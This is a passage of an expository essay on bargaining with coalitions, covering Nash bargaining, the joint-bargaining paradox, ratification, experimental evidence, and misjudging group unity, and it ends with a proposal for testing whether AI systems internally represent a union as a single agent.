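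The theory usually starts from the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without agreement. Suppose a firm and a union have £100 to divide, and a strike would leave the firm with £20 and the union with £10. If the firm gets f and the union gets u, the solution maximises

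(f − 20) × (u − 10), where f + u = 100.

They gain £70 between them by agreeing. The product of their gains is largest when each gains £35, so the firm gets £55 and the union £45.

This assumes that both have linear utility, meaning that each extra pound is worth as much to them as the last. A party that cares most about its first few pounds has more to fear from a breakdown, so it gets less. If two parties are dividing 1 unit, get nothing without agreement, and have utilities x and √(1 − x), the product of their utilities is largest when x = 2/3, which leaves the more cautious party with a third.

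Nash showed that his bargaining solution is the only one that meets four conditions. The agreement must be Pareto-optimal. Parties in identical positions must get the same utility. Changing the scale used to measure a party's utility must not change the agreement. Removing options the parties would not have chosen must not change it either.

### When joining forces makes things worse

Suppose Ana, Ben and an investor can start a business worth 1 unit, but only if all three agree on how to divide it. All have linear utility and get nothing without a deal. If they bargain as three parties, the product of their shares is largest at 1/3 each. If Ana and Ben bargain as one party, that party and the investor get 1/2 each, which leaves Ana and Ben with 1/4 each.

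This is the joint-bargaining paradox, which John Harsanyi described in 1977. It also occurs in groups larger than three. If k of n parties merge, each of them gets 1/(k × (n − k + 1)) instead of 1/n, which is less unless everyone merges. For example, if five of ten parties merge, each one's share falls from 1/10 to 1/30.

When Ana and Ben bargain separately, each can veto the deal and gets a share for agreeing to it. Once they merge, the investor needs only one other party's consent.

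The result is different if any two of the three can start the business and keep the whole unit. Nobody knows in advance who will be left out, so each can expect 1/3 on average. If Ana and Ben commit to acting together, they get 1/2 each and the investor gets nothing. They need some way to enforce the commitment, because the investor would offer Ana 0.6 to break it.

Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, treat a coalition as an "institutional player" whose preferences they build from those of its members. Their solution applies Nash's both between the groups and inside each one. It maximises

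(x_1 − d_1)^(1/c_1) × (x_2 − d_2)^(1/c_2) × … × (x_n − d_n)^(1/c_n),

where x_i is what person i gets, d_i is what she gets without agreement, and c_i is the size of her group. For Ana, Ben and the investor, this is √a × √b × v, which is largest when a and b are 1/4 and v is 1/2. The paradox therefore remains whenever everyone has to agree. Chae and Heidhues show that a coalition can still be profitable in other situations.

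Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, proved that five other solutions from the literature give the same answer when everyone has to agree. They also discuss the property that, if a group's members are all in the same position, one of them can bargain for the group without changing what any member gets. The investor therefore loses nothing by thinking of Ana and Ben as one person.

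*A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, an earlier version of the paper, adds that the paradox matters less when members can't leave. Its example is countries, each made up of local governments, bargaining over greenhouse gases. A local government can't choose to negotiate alone, so it can't act on the fact that it would do better that way.

### How two people can keep two voices

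Other economists have removed the paradox by letting a merged party's bargaining power grow with its size. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of solutions in which a group of size c has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is a constant of at least zero. If α is 0, size doesn't matter and the paradox returns. If α is 1, Ana and Ben have twice the investor's power, so they get 2/3 between them and lose nothing by merging. If α is 2, they get 4/5.

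Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, models the talks step by step. In an earlier model, each coalition picks a member at random to propose a division of everything, and the other members accept or refuse it. A lottery then selects one coalition's proposal for the other coalitions to accept or refuse. After a refusal, the coalitions usually start again, but sometimes the proposer drops out for good. Every coalition is equally likely to win the lottery, so when Ana and Ben merge, the investor's chance of winning rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The 2005 model removes the paradox by making a coalition's chance of winning proportional to its size.

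He applies this to an example where two of three players can merge. If the two can earn nothing extra without the third, merging lowers each one's expected payoff from 1.135 to 1.125 under the old rule but raises it to 1.167 under the new one. If the two can earn something extra by themselves, each gains from merging under both rules.

One drawback is that a coalition can gain by recruiting people who contribute nothing. Suppose Ana and the investor can make 1 unit together and would split it equally. If Ana brings along a cousin who adds nothing, Vidal-Puga's formula gives Ana 7/12, the cousin 1/12 and the investor only 1/3. He defends this by arguing that even someone who contributes nothing may have bargaining power. An investor might fairly answer that she would refuse to let the cousin join the negotiation.

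Imai and Watanabe question the assumption that a coalition has to act as one player. In their model, which Imai summarises in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, two coalition members, Ana and Ben, sign a contract about how to share their winnings and then bargain separately. With linear utility, everyone gets what they would have got without the contract.

| Solution | How the investor has to treat Ana and Ben | Their total share |
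|---|---|---|
| Chae and Heidhues | One party with one voice | 1/2 |
| Chae and Moulin, with α = 1 | One party with twice the weight | 2/3 |
| Vidal-Puga | One party that is twice as likely to make the final proposal | 2/3 |
| Imai and Watanabe | Two people who will share their winnings | 2/3 |

Imai also shows that the contract can matter if utility isn't linear. Suppose the investor's utility is linear but Ana's and Ben's are the square roots of what they get. If all three bargained separately, the investor would get 1/2 of the unit and Ana and Ben would get 1/4 each. If Ana or Ben bargained for both, the pair would get only 1/3.

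But suppose they agree that Ben will get 0.6 times the square of the pair's combined share, y, and Ana will get the rest. Ben's utility, √(0.6y²), is proportional to y, so he now bargains as boldly as the investor. Ana accepts any offer that is good enough for Ben, so his boldness determines what the pair gets. If both keep their right to make proposals, they get 2/3 of the total, which gives Ben 0.27 and Ana 0.40. The pair can therefore get 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, depending on the kind of coalition they form.

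Merging can also help people who bargain in separate places. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues consider cable companies in two towns, each negotiating with its own local broadcaster. If the companies merge, the owners each have income from both towns, so they have less to fear if talks break down in one.

At the Nash solution, both sides would give up the same amount to avoid a tiny chance that talks break down. Suppose a broadcaster and a cable owner divide 1 unit in each town, broadcasters have linear utility, and each owner's utility is the square root of her income. If the chance of a breakdown is ε, a broadcaster who expects 1 − x would give up about ε × (1 − x), and an owner who expects x from her only town would give up about 2εx. These amounts are equal when x is 1/3, so the owner gets 1/3. If two owners merge and share all their income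 equally, together they would give up only about 1.17εx to avoid a breakdown in one town, so they get 0.46 in each town.

Chae and Heidhues also note that, in general, no single utility function can describe a coalition's behaviour, which is the problem that the theorems about duels and cakes raised. They therefore work with the amounts that members would give up.

### Deals that have to go back to the members

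So far the coalition's members have all accepted whatever it agreed to, but a union's negotiators usually have to put a deal to a vote, and a government may need its legislature to approve a treaty. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that such limits can make a negotiator stronger, because the other side can't win concessions that the negotiator has no power to make. The political scientist Robert Putnam developed the idea in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which describes diplomacy as a two-level game in which leaders bargain both with each other and with their own supporters. The fewer deals a leader's supporters would ratify, the better the terms she can demand, but the greater the risk that no deal will satisfy both sides.

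Suppose a firm would pay a rise of up to 8% to avoid a strike, and a union's leader would accept anything above 2%. If both have linear utility and the leader can sign on her own, the Nash bargaining solution is 5%. If the members must approve the deal and everyone knows they will reject anything below 6%, the deal must be between 6% and 8%. But if the members would accept 4%, their vote doesn't change the outcome, because they would approve the 5% deal.

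The vote becomes a gamble when the leader doesn't know how much the firm can afford. Suppose its limit is 8% with probability q and 5% otherwise, and that a strike is as bad for her as a 2% rise. Without a vote, she gets 5% from the richer firm and 3.5% from the poorer one. With members who insist on 6%, she gets 6% or a strike. The vote helps her on average only if

6q + 2(1 − q) > 5q + 3.5(1 − q),

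which is true when q is above 0.6.

The vote also gives the union no advantage if the firm doesn't know about the members' limit. The City of Portland may not have known about such a limit when it signed the deal that its striking workers then voted down.

The political scientist Macartan Humphreys argues that earlier models underestimated ratifiers by assuming that they don't act strategically. In his model, ratifiers act strategically, and the need for ratification helps negotiators even in settings where other models showed no effect. He finds that a negotiator benefits when her own side is united on the issues where the negotiators agree and divided on the issues where they disagree.

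### Whose votes the other side needs

The number of votes a deal needs also affects its terms. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo (2024) model two groups that divide a fixed surplus and must each ratify the division. A group's total share doesn't depend on its size, as in Chae and Moulin's family when α is 0. But the share rises with the majority the group requires for ratification, and a larger required majority also makes the division within the group more equal.

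The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* gives the example of a treaty between the United States and Canada. If a simple majority of senators can ratify the treaty, Canada can propose a deal that is good for only 26 of the 50 states, but if ratification takes two-thirds, the deal has to be good for 34.

The larger majority also lets each state demand more for its vote. If Canada needs 26 states and one of them holds out for more, Canada can turn to any of the 24 it had planned to leave out. If it needs 34, it has only 16 alternatives. An outsider who thought of the United States as one agent would miss the chance to make its states compete with each other.

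A group that delegates its negotiations is easier to bargain with as a single party. Members outside the negotiating team know that they can't shape a better deal, so they will vote for a worse one. An example from the University of Utah is a 1944 treaty on rivers shared by the United States and Mexico. The United States got more water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and Mexico got more from the Colorado, which mostly supplied farmers in California. Much of the negotiation went through the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman was from Texas. The treaty still needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could favour one state at the expense of others.

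This seems to conflict with Schelling's advice that a group might want to delegate to its toughest member. But a tough delegate helps only if the other side can't reach a deal without her agreement. In Sethi and Yoo's model, the members who are left out still vote, so the other side can win them over by offering them little.

### Why a group may bargain harder than its members

Members may also want different things from a negotiation than they would alone. In *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group*, Anesi and Buisseret (2023) consider a group that negotiates repeatedly with an outsider and doesn't know how much the outsider needs. They find that every member who might lose control of later offers favours a tougher offer now than she would make on her own.

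Suppose a trade bloc wants a neighbouring country to open its market this year and again next year, and each member would make a concession in return. The neighbour's cost of agreeing is either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and only the neighbour knows which. A member who gains 8 from the open market would offer 4, because a certain gain of 4 is better than an even chance of 6. A member who gains 5 would offer 2, because an even chance of 3 is better than a certain 1. If they knew the neighbour's cost, they would agree to offer exactly that amount.

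The bloc can find out whether its neighbour's cost is low or high by making a tough offer this year. Suppose next year counts half as much as this year. A low-cost neighbour will accept 3 but not less, because accepting reveals its cost and so gets it only 2 next year. A high-cost neighbour will refuse 3. The bloc learns nothing from an offer of 4, because both kinds of neighbour accept it.

Now suppose a member gains 6 this year and is equally likely to gain 5 or 8 next year. The table shows each offer's value to her over the two years.

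| Who makes next year's offer | Generous offer of 4 now | Tough offer of 3 now |
|---|---|---|
| She does | 2 + 0.5 × 2.75 = 3.38 | 1.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 3.25 |
| Another member, whose gain is also 5 or 8 | 2 + 0.5 × 2.38 = 3.19 | 1.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 3.25 |

A coalition member who was in charge of negotiating with a neighbour both this year and next would make the generous offer. If someone else will decide next year, she prefers the tough offer, because it would reveal the neighbour's cost, and once all the members know that cost, it no longer matters who decides. An outsider who learned each member's preferences in private talks would therefore underestimate how hard the members will bargain together.

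Members who badly want a deal dislike this toughness. Anesi and Buisseret show that they can reduce it by handing control to a colleague who makes tough offers only because she fears being outvoted later. Once she is sure of staying in charge, she will make the generous offer. In the model, such trades continue until one member holds all the power. The outsider can then safely model the group as one agent, but he needs to know which member's preferences to use.

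Anesi and Buisseret connect their first result to experiments in which groups behaved more aggressively than individuals, including in the ultimatum game, where one side proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse. But their explanation depends on future rounds, so it can't account for more aggressive behaviour by groups that play only once.

### When some of the members can leave together

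A group's members may also be able to leave and make their own arrangements. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend Nash's solution to cover this. As usual, they subtract what each person would get without agreement from her payoff, then multiply the results. What several people could get by leaving together only limits which agreements are possible.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are dividing 12 units, and none of them gets anything without agreement. They take 4 each. If Ana would get 3 without agreement, they divide the remaining 9 equally, and she ends up with 6, even though the equal split already gave her more than 3. If instead Ana and Ben could leave together and get 3 each, the division stays the same, because they already have 4 each. If they could get 5 each by leaving, at least one of them must get 5 in the agreement to keep them from leaving, and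 the solution gives 5 to one of them and 3.5 to each of the others.

In that example, we treated what Ana and Ben could get as fixed. But what a coalition can get often depends on what everyone else does after it leaves. Vohra and Ray give the example of three countries that can cut pollution. If we make the countries identical, a cut of z costs a country z³/3, and each country's payoff is the total of all three cuts minus the cost of its own.

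| Who cooperates | Cut by each cooperating country | Payoff to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | √3 | 3.46 | 10.39 |
| Two | √2 | 2.89 each, and 3.50 for the outsider | 9.27 |
| None | – | 2.67 | 8.00 |

The three countries get the highest total payoff when they all cooperate, but a country that leaves gets 3.50 instead of 3.46, because the other two will keep cutting pollution. Giving every country enough to stay would take 10.49, but they have only 10.39 to share. Vohra and Ray's solution therefore predicts that two countries will cooperate and the third will stay out. An observer who treated the three as a single agent with a shared interest in clean air would expect them all to cooperate.

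The country leaves only because it expects the other two to stay together. In another of Vohra and Ray's examples, three firms form a cartel to keep prices high. If one leaves, the other two also split up and the firm that left gains nothing, so its threat to leave is not credible. In a third example, firms pool their research. If one leaves, the others stay together and outcompete it. A member considering leaving therefore has to decide whether to model its former partners as a unit.

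### Experiments with real bargainers

Berninghaus, Güth and Keser (1999), in *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, tested whether people merge into one bargaining party when it benefits them. In each of 20 rounds, a player X could divide 97 points with a player Z, and a player Y could divide another 97 with the same Z. If X and Y both voted to merge, they bargained with Z over all 194 points and split what they got equally. Without a deal, X got nothing, Y got 24 and Z got 11 from each separate negotiation, while a merged pair got 36 and Z got 22. Each party stated a demand and a lower figure it would settle for. The 144 students kept their roles throughout but changed partners.

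| | Predicted, separate | Predicted, merged | Actual, separate | Actual, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for X | 43 | 52 | 41.0 | 42.1 |
| Points for Y | 55 | 52 | 44.5 | 42.1 |
| Points for Z | 96 | 90 | 84.6 | 69.8 |
| Negotiations that failed | – | – | 11.6% | 22.7% |

The Nash solution predicts that Y will refuse to merge. Y players voted for merging less often than X players (51% against 77%), but 40% of the bargaining was still collective. Merging made no significant difference to what X and Y got, though Y's loss only just missed significance. It reduced Z's payoff by about 15 points and the three players' combined payoff by about 16.

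The students who chose to merge were tougher bargainers. X players who had voted for a merger said they would settle for no less than 47.2 points each in one, on average, compared with 43.6 for those who had voted against it. For Y players the figures were 48.8 and 39.7. Z players expected a merged pair to be strong and were willing to settle for less, but more negotiations failed anyway. *Unity suggests strength* (2003), the study's published version, attributes Z's loss to these failures. An employer who assumes that a new union is as demanding as the average worker may similarly underestimate it, because the workers who chose to join may be more demanding than average.

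A union's size may matter less to real bargainers than the theory predicts. Berninghaus and colleagues report that in another experiment, employers did not adjust their claims to the union's size as the Nash solution predicts. *Decentralized versus collective bargaining* (Berninghaus, Güth and Lechler, 2002), an earlier study with only two possible contracts, found that players responded sensibly to their strategic position, but again not as the Nash solution predicts.

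*Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) studied threats to leave someone out. In the main experiment, one "big" player and two "small" ones had five minutes to divide 100 points by chatting online. The big player could instead make a deal with just one small player, but the pair would then have only 10, 30 or 90 points to divide, depending on the session. The small players could get no points without the big one.

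Two standard theories, the Shapley value and the nucleolus, make different predictions. The Shapley value gives each player what they add to a group, averaged over every order in which people could join. The nucleolus makes the least satisfied coalition as well off as possible. Lu and Stancsics didn't test Vohra and Ray's solution, but its predictions are easy to work out. If the big player and one partner would have 90 points as a pair, they would take 45 each, so the big player can insist on 45 from the full group. If they would have only 10 or 30, the big player can't credibly threaten to form a pair, and everyone gets a third.

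| Points a pair could divide | Big player's average | Vohra and Ray | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 33 | 37 | 33 |
| 30 | 35 | 33 | 43 | 33 |
| 90 | 41 | 45 | 63 | 90 |

Vohra and Ray's solution comes closest overall, but this may be partly luck. Equal splits were the most common result in every session, and the big player did very well only by leaving someone out. The average of 41 therefore combines several kinds of deal. In another session, with 36 of the 144 students, one player added nothing to any group. Under both standard theories, such a player gets nothing, but players in this role got 20 points on average, which suggests that fairness mattered too.

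### When to bargain with the bloc

An outsider can check whether it is safe to treat a coalition as one party by asking how its members would respond to her planned offer. She lists the sets of members who could block the deal or leave together, and asks whether each set would gain by doing so. If none would, the members' disagreements are unlikely to change the result, and she can bargain with the coalition as a whole. If some would, she needs to model those members separately, though she can still treat the rest as a unit.

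Any two of Ana, Ben and Carla can reject the manager's offer. If the manager offers 4% more pay, and Ana and Ben both clearly prefer this to a strike, she can negotiate with the union as a single party. If Ben is unsure, the manager has to find out what he wants and what Carla could offer him for his vote.

The manager should be more careful if the members have only just chosen to unite, because they may be tougher together than they seemed separately. She should also find out how many votes a deal needs before relying on a negotiator's signature. If the union required all three votes, Carla could block the 4% offer by herself, and the manager would have to offer shorter hours as well.

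## Mistakes about how united a group is

An observer can misjudge how united a group is by seeing a shared plan where the members are acting separately, or by missing a plan that they share. A manager makes the first mistake if three drivers fall ill on the same Monday and she takes it for a strike. She makes the second if they are on strike and she believes they are just ill.

Both mistakes damage cooperation. A manager who sees a plan that doesn't exist may break off talks with a union that has kept its word. A manager who misses a real plan may keep making concessions to a union that has one member at a time break its agreements, then blames that member. The union may want to look divided, since a negotiator whose members might reject a deal can sometimes demand better terms.

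### One broken agreement

Suppose the manager and the union have agreed to keep their talks confidential. A newspaper then prints the firm's latest offer, and the manager discovers that Carla leaked it. Beforehand, the manager thought there was a 0.2 chance that the union would order a leak, in which case a leak was certain. If the union didn't order one, there was a 0.1 chance that a member would leak the offer on her own. By Bayes' rule,

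P(ordered | leak) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.20 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71.

The union probably ordered the leak, but there is still a 0.29 chance that Carla acted alone.

The probability that the union ordered the leak depends heavily on the union's size. If it had thirty members, each as likely to leak as these three and each deciding independently, the chance that at least one would leak without orders would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. The probability that the union ordered the leak would then be only 0.28.

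Now suppose the manager assumed from the start that the union acts as one. Her hypotheses don't include "Carla acted alone", so she is certain that the union broke the agreement. Later evidence can't change her mind, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. If Ana and Ben condemn the leak, she will conclude that they are lying.

Her certainty can change what she does next. Suppose she loses 4 points if she keeps negotiating with a union that ordered the leak, because it will leak again. She loses 12 if she calls off the talks and the union didn't order it, because Ana and Ben were ready to sign. She loses nothing if she makes the right decision.

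| What the manager assumes | Chance that the union ordered it | Expected cost of carrying on | Expected cost of calling off the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The union or Carla may be responsible | 0.71 | 2.86 | 3.43 |
| The union acts as one | 1 | 4 | 0 |

With these costs, she should call off the talks only if the probability that the union cheated is above 0.75. So she can be right to continue them even though she thinks the union probably cheated.

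The manager could also ask the union to discipline Carla. Suppose a union that didn't order the leak would agree 80% of the time, and one that did would agree 20% of the time. If the union agrees, the probability that it ordered the leak falls to 0.38. If it refuses, the probability rises to 0.91. The manager would have no reason to ask if she were already certain whether the union ordered the leak.

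Assuming a group is united does more harm when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the manager ends all cooperation after any leak, though the union never orders one. If there is a 10% chance each month that some member leaks, the agreement would last ten months on average and have a 28% chance of surviving a year. With thirty members, it would last about six weeks.

Accepting every excuse is no better, because the union could then order a leak whenever it wanted. The manager can protect herself by counting the leaks. If the union either orders a leak every month or never does, the probability that it is ordering them rises to 0.96 after leaks in two successive months.

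### Governments that looked more united than they were

Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, proposes that statesmen tend to overestimate how centralised and coordinated other governments are. In the late 1880s, for example, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Each therefore became more suspicious of the other, and each could believe that the other was mistaking its friendly policy for a hostile one.

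In 1918, the Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was preparing to intervene in Siberia with British and French agreement, even without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly with the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority in Japan that favoured doing so.

Jervis's explanation is that outsiders see only the finished policy. They know little about the bargaining, misunderstandings and disobedience behind it, so they look for a rational plan that would account for it. They do this even though they know no such plan would explain their own government's policies.

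Jervis's cases illustrate the tendency but don't measure how common it is. He gives better evidence in a footnote, where he observes that Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tend to see the other party as more disciplined and united. These views contradict each other, so at least one party must be mistaken, however united the two really are. He also cites research on labour disputes, in which each side may wrongly believe that a head office controls the other.

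In some of his examples, observers miss a plan. Governments that asked German diplomats about Nazi foreign policy were often misled, because the diplomats didn't know Hitler's plans or didn't sympathise with them. Germany and Japan sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors to deceive their enemies more effectively. An observer who inferred German policy from individual diplomats' sincere beliefs would have got it wrong.

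Correcting a bias isn't always worthwhile. Jervis thinks statesmen also see other states as more hostile than they are, but points out they may still prefer this error to the opposite one. They have to weigh the likelihood and harm of needless tension against those of trusting an enemy. The same reasoning applies to unity. Because the team usually stayed together, the developers of Overseer, the team-monitoring program, accepted that it would miss some disagreements.

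Outsiders can also misread a government because its own officials garble its messages. Casler and Jost (2025) use archives from six countries to compare two crises involving India. In 1962, India's rules made it harder for leaders and officials to share information. China received unclear signals and misjudged India, and the two countries went to war. By the 1965 war with Pakistan, reforms had brought Indian leaders and officials into more regular contact. India's messages were clearer, which helped India and Pakistan understand each other at a summit in 1966.

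Comparing India in 1962 with India in 1965 rules out some explanations, such as a difference in political regime. But India faced different opponents in the two crises, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the reforms. If Casler and Jost are right, treating India's messages as the view of a single agent was much safer in 1965 than in 1962.

### More mind for the group, less for its members

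Psychologists have found that the more people see a group as having a mind of its own, the less of a mind they tend to see in each member. In the first of four studies, 24 people rated how far each of 20 groups, including the US Marine Corps and all Facebook users, could make plans, have intentions and think for itself. They also rated the average member of each group on the same abilities. Groups with higher ratings tended to have members with lower ratings (a correlation of −0.60). A second study with 20 other groups found a correlation of −0.71.

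These correlations could reflect real differences between marines and Facebook users, so the third study varied the descriptions of the same student clubs. Some of its 62 participants read that a drama club's members were all seniors from one town who shared a house. Others read that the members came from around the world and lived all over the city.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Close-knit clubs | Loose clubs |
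|---|---|---|
| The club has a mind | 4.48 | 3.15 |
| The average member has a mind | 5.43 | 6.05 |
| The average member is responsible for what the club does | 4.49 | 3.38 |

Participants therefore saw the members of close-knit clubs as thinking for themselves somewhat less, but blamed them more for what the club did. They still ascribed more mind to the members than to the club. Belonging to a united group reduced the mind ascribed to individuals much more in the fourth study, which used animated fish. The average fish scored 2.52 for mind when the shoal moved in a coordinated way, and 5.16 when it didn't.

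*The paradox of group mind* suggests that the trade-off depends partly on how people describe the group. "People in a group" may seem to have more mind than "a group of people", because the first phrase draws attention to the individuals.

If this happened to the manager, she might underestimate the chance that a member would leak without orders from the union. If she put that chance at 0.05 instead of 0.1, her estimate of the probability that the union ordered the leak would rise from 0.71 to 0.83, enough to make her call off the talks. But the studies measured general impressions of groups and didn't test whether people reason this way about a particular breach.

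### Punishing members who did nothing

During the 2014 Dutch cup final, a few Ajax supporters threw fireworks onto the pitch and damaged the stadium. The authorities fined the club €70,000 and banned all its supporters from matches between the two teams for three years. Pereira and van Prooijen (2018), in *Why we sometimes punish the innocent*, use this example to introduce three experiments on whether people are more willing to punish a whole group when it looks close-knit.

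In the first experiment, 203 people read about vandalism in a village near a summer camp. Some read that one teenager did it. Others read that two unidentified members of a group did it, and that the group's members were either strangers or friends from the same sports team. In the second experiment, 62 students saw a man make a rude gesture behind an experimenter's back. He was alone, with two apparent strangers, or with two friends in matching hockey sweaters. The third experiment compared only the two kinds of group.

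| Average support for punishment | Lone offender | Whole group, loose | Whole group, close-knit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 5.57 | 4.20 | 4.78 |
| Experiment 2 | 2.52 | 1.71 | 2.46 |
| Experiment 3 | – | 4.33 | 4.78 |

In all three experiments, people supported punishing the close-knit group more than the loose one. In the second, they supported punishing three friends about as much as punishing a lone offender.

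The first result may not be a mistake, since friends are more likely than strangers to know who the vandals were and to protect them. The second result is harder to defend this way, because participants had seen who made the gesture and could learn little from the matching sweaters about whether his friends approved. But that experiment had only about 20 people in each condition, and the differences in the other two experiments were about half a point.

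These participants were onlookers, who had less reason to be angry than victims. Pereira and van Prooijen also review studies of victims, including one in which participants had to drink something very sour that another group had chosen for them. Victims, too, are harsher towards close-knit groups, at least when the group can't retaliate. Some take revenge on a member who had nothing to do with the offence.

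Part of the explanation may be that people infer too much about a group from one member. According to *Lost in the crowd*, they generalise more from their experience with a single member, and are more confident in their conclusions, when the group looks like a unit.

### Groups are more competitive than individuals

An observer who correctly treats a group as one agent can still go wrong by expecting it to behave like one person. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in situations where the two sides' interests partly conflict, and found that groups were generally more competitive. The difference was larger when members made a joint decision, when participants could communicate freely, and when the conflict of interest was severe. It was smaller when the experimenters made the opponent reciprocate whatever the participants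 did.

*Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) tested the difference again with 398 students. Some expected to play against one other student. The rest believed they belonged to a group of about ten, which would play another group and decide by majority vote. In fact, every student chose alone and played only once.

In the standard version of the game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, 43% of individuals competed, compared with 69% of group members. Across all five versions, the figures were 63% and 74%. The other four versions gave one side more power, and in three of them groups and individuals differed by at most three percentage points. Wildschut and Insko found no significant evidence that unequal power changes the effect, but they couldn't rule out a small change.

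Group members distrusted their opponents more than individuals did, and cared more about beating them. But the students who belonged to a group also faced one, so the experiment can't show how seeing a union as a group would affect the way a single manager treats it. To find that out, researchers would need to compare individuals who face a group with individuals who face one person.

### When treating a group as one makes it one

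Blaming the whole group on purpose can also make sense. The manager may know that Carla acted alone and still penalise the union, to give Ana and Ben a reason to prevent the next leak. They work with Carla every day, so they are much more likely than the manager to notice whom she talks to.

Suppose Ana and Ben can reduce the monthly chance of an unauthorised leak from 0.1 to 0.02 by monitoring everyone, which costs the union 1 a month. If the manager's penalty for a leak is 20, monitoring saves the union 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 a month, so it is worthwhile. If the penalty is 10, monitoring saves only 0.8, so they won't do it.

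Once they are keeping watch, leaks are rarer, and any leak that does occur is more likely to be the union's doing:

P(ordered | leak) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.93.

The manager who blames the union for every leak used to be wrong 29% of the time. Because she acted on her model of the union, it has become more accurate, and she is now wrong 7% of the time.

Punishing a whole group works only if its members can control one another. Ajax can search bags at the gate and exclude troublemakers, and a fine gives the club a reason to do it. But most of the supporters affected by the ban could not have prevented the fireworks. The group must also still have something to lose. If the manager ends cooperation for good after the first leak, Ana and Ben have no reason to prevent a second.

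Penalties may also unite a group against whoever imposes them. If the manager docks Ana's pay for something Carla did, Ana may side with Carla. The union would then act more like a single agent, but one that wants to retaliate against the manager.

An experiment on loyalty within groups shows another way the policy could fail. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015), 236 women played one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma after talking to their opponent by video. Some played for themselves, and others for a group of three that would share its winnings. Half of each set expected to discuss their choices afterwards with the two people on their side of the room, and the other half expected their choices to stay private.

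| Share of competitive choices | Private | Open to discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 17% | 14% |
| Group members | 26% | 50% |

Having to answer to the group made its members more competitive towards outsiders. They were also much more likely than individuals to think that their own side wanted them to compete. Members who police one another will therefore enforce what they think the group wants, which may be the opposite of what the outsider wants.

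This experiment included no penalty for groups that competed, so it doesn't show whether a penalty would have turned the pressure towards cooperation. Pereira and van Prooijen measured support for collective punishment, not its effects, so their experiments don't settle this either. Researchers could test the argument directly by threatening some groups with a joint penalty for any member's competitive choice, then checking whether members restrained one another and whether they became more hostile to the other side.

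The manager might try a milder version that doesn't end the talks, in which the union loses something after a leak and gets it back if it disciplines the person responsible. This gives Ana and Ben a reason to act, but it also gives a union that ordered the leak a reason to discipline Carla. If such a union would now discipline her 60% of the time instead of 20%, seeing her disciplined should lower the manager's probability that the union ordered the leak only from 0.71 to 0.65, a much smaller drop than before.

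## Whether AI systems represent coalitions as units

To find out whether the manager thinks of the union as one mind, we can only watch what she does and ask her questions. If an AI system negotiated in her place, researchers could also read its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input, and change them to see what happens.

### What would count as a representation

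Suppose an AI system knows what Ana, Ben and Carla each want, and also has the information that their union wants higher pay. That information represents the union as a unit if it can change while the information about each member stays the same, and if the system uses it to predict what the union will do and to respond to the union.

The union's aim usually matches what most members want, so researchers need cases where the two differ. Suppose the union voted to demand higher pay, but Ben has since decided he would rather have shorter hours. The system knows this, but Ben has told nobody in the union. Two of the three members now want shorter hours, while the union's negotiators still demand higher pay. The table lists four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

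| Evidence | Test | If the system represents the union's aim | If it only has facts about members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | It makes the negotiators an offer | It offers more pay | It offers shorter hours |
| Answers to counterfactual questions | "What would the union demand tomorrow if strangers replaced Ben and Carla?" | "Pay" | It can't tell |
| A variable readable from activations | A classifier trained on other stories reads the union's aim from the network | The classifier reads "pay" | It reads "hours", like the majority |
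| A change in behaviour when researchers alter that variable | They change the union's aim to "hours" inside the network | It offers shorter hours, but still says that Ana wants pay | Its offer changes only if they alter what it holds about the members |

The system could make the right offer because it has learned that unions usually want higher pay. Counterfactual questions are harder to answer by luck, but the system may answer them using knowledge that it doesn't use when it chooses an offer. A classifier can also find information that the network never uses. Altering the variable for the union's goal shows whether the network uses it, though researchers should also try offers that their stories never mentioned. For example, if they change the goal from pay to shorter hours, the system should treat a four-day week as an offer the union would welcome. If the change only makes the system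 write "hours" instead of "pay", they may have found only where it stores a word.

### Programs built to handle groups

In a hand-written program, the group's aim is a variable because the designers made it one, as in Composable Team Hierarchies and the Imagined We hunters. Albrecht and Stone describe older examples from robot soccer. One program has several models of an opposing team, each giving the probable positions of all its players, and uses Bayes' rule to find the model that fits best. In another, a newcomer joins a team without being told its plan. The newcomer has a playbook that gives every player a role in each play, and looks for the play that best matches what its teammates are doing. Others use a library of team plans to work out which players have split off into subteams and each subteam's role. These programs meet the strictest standard in the table by design, since changing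 the play changes what they do.

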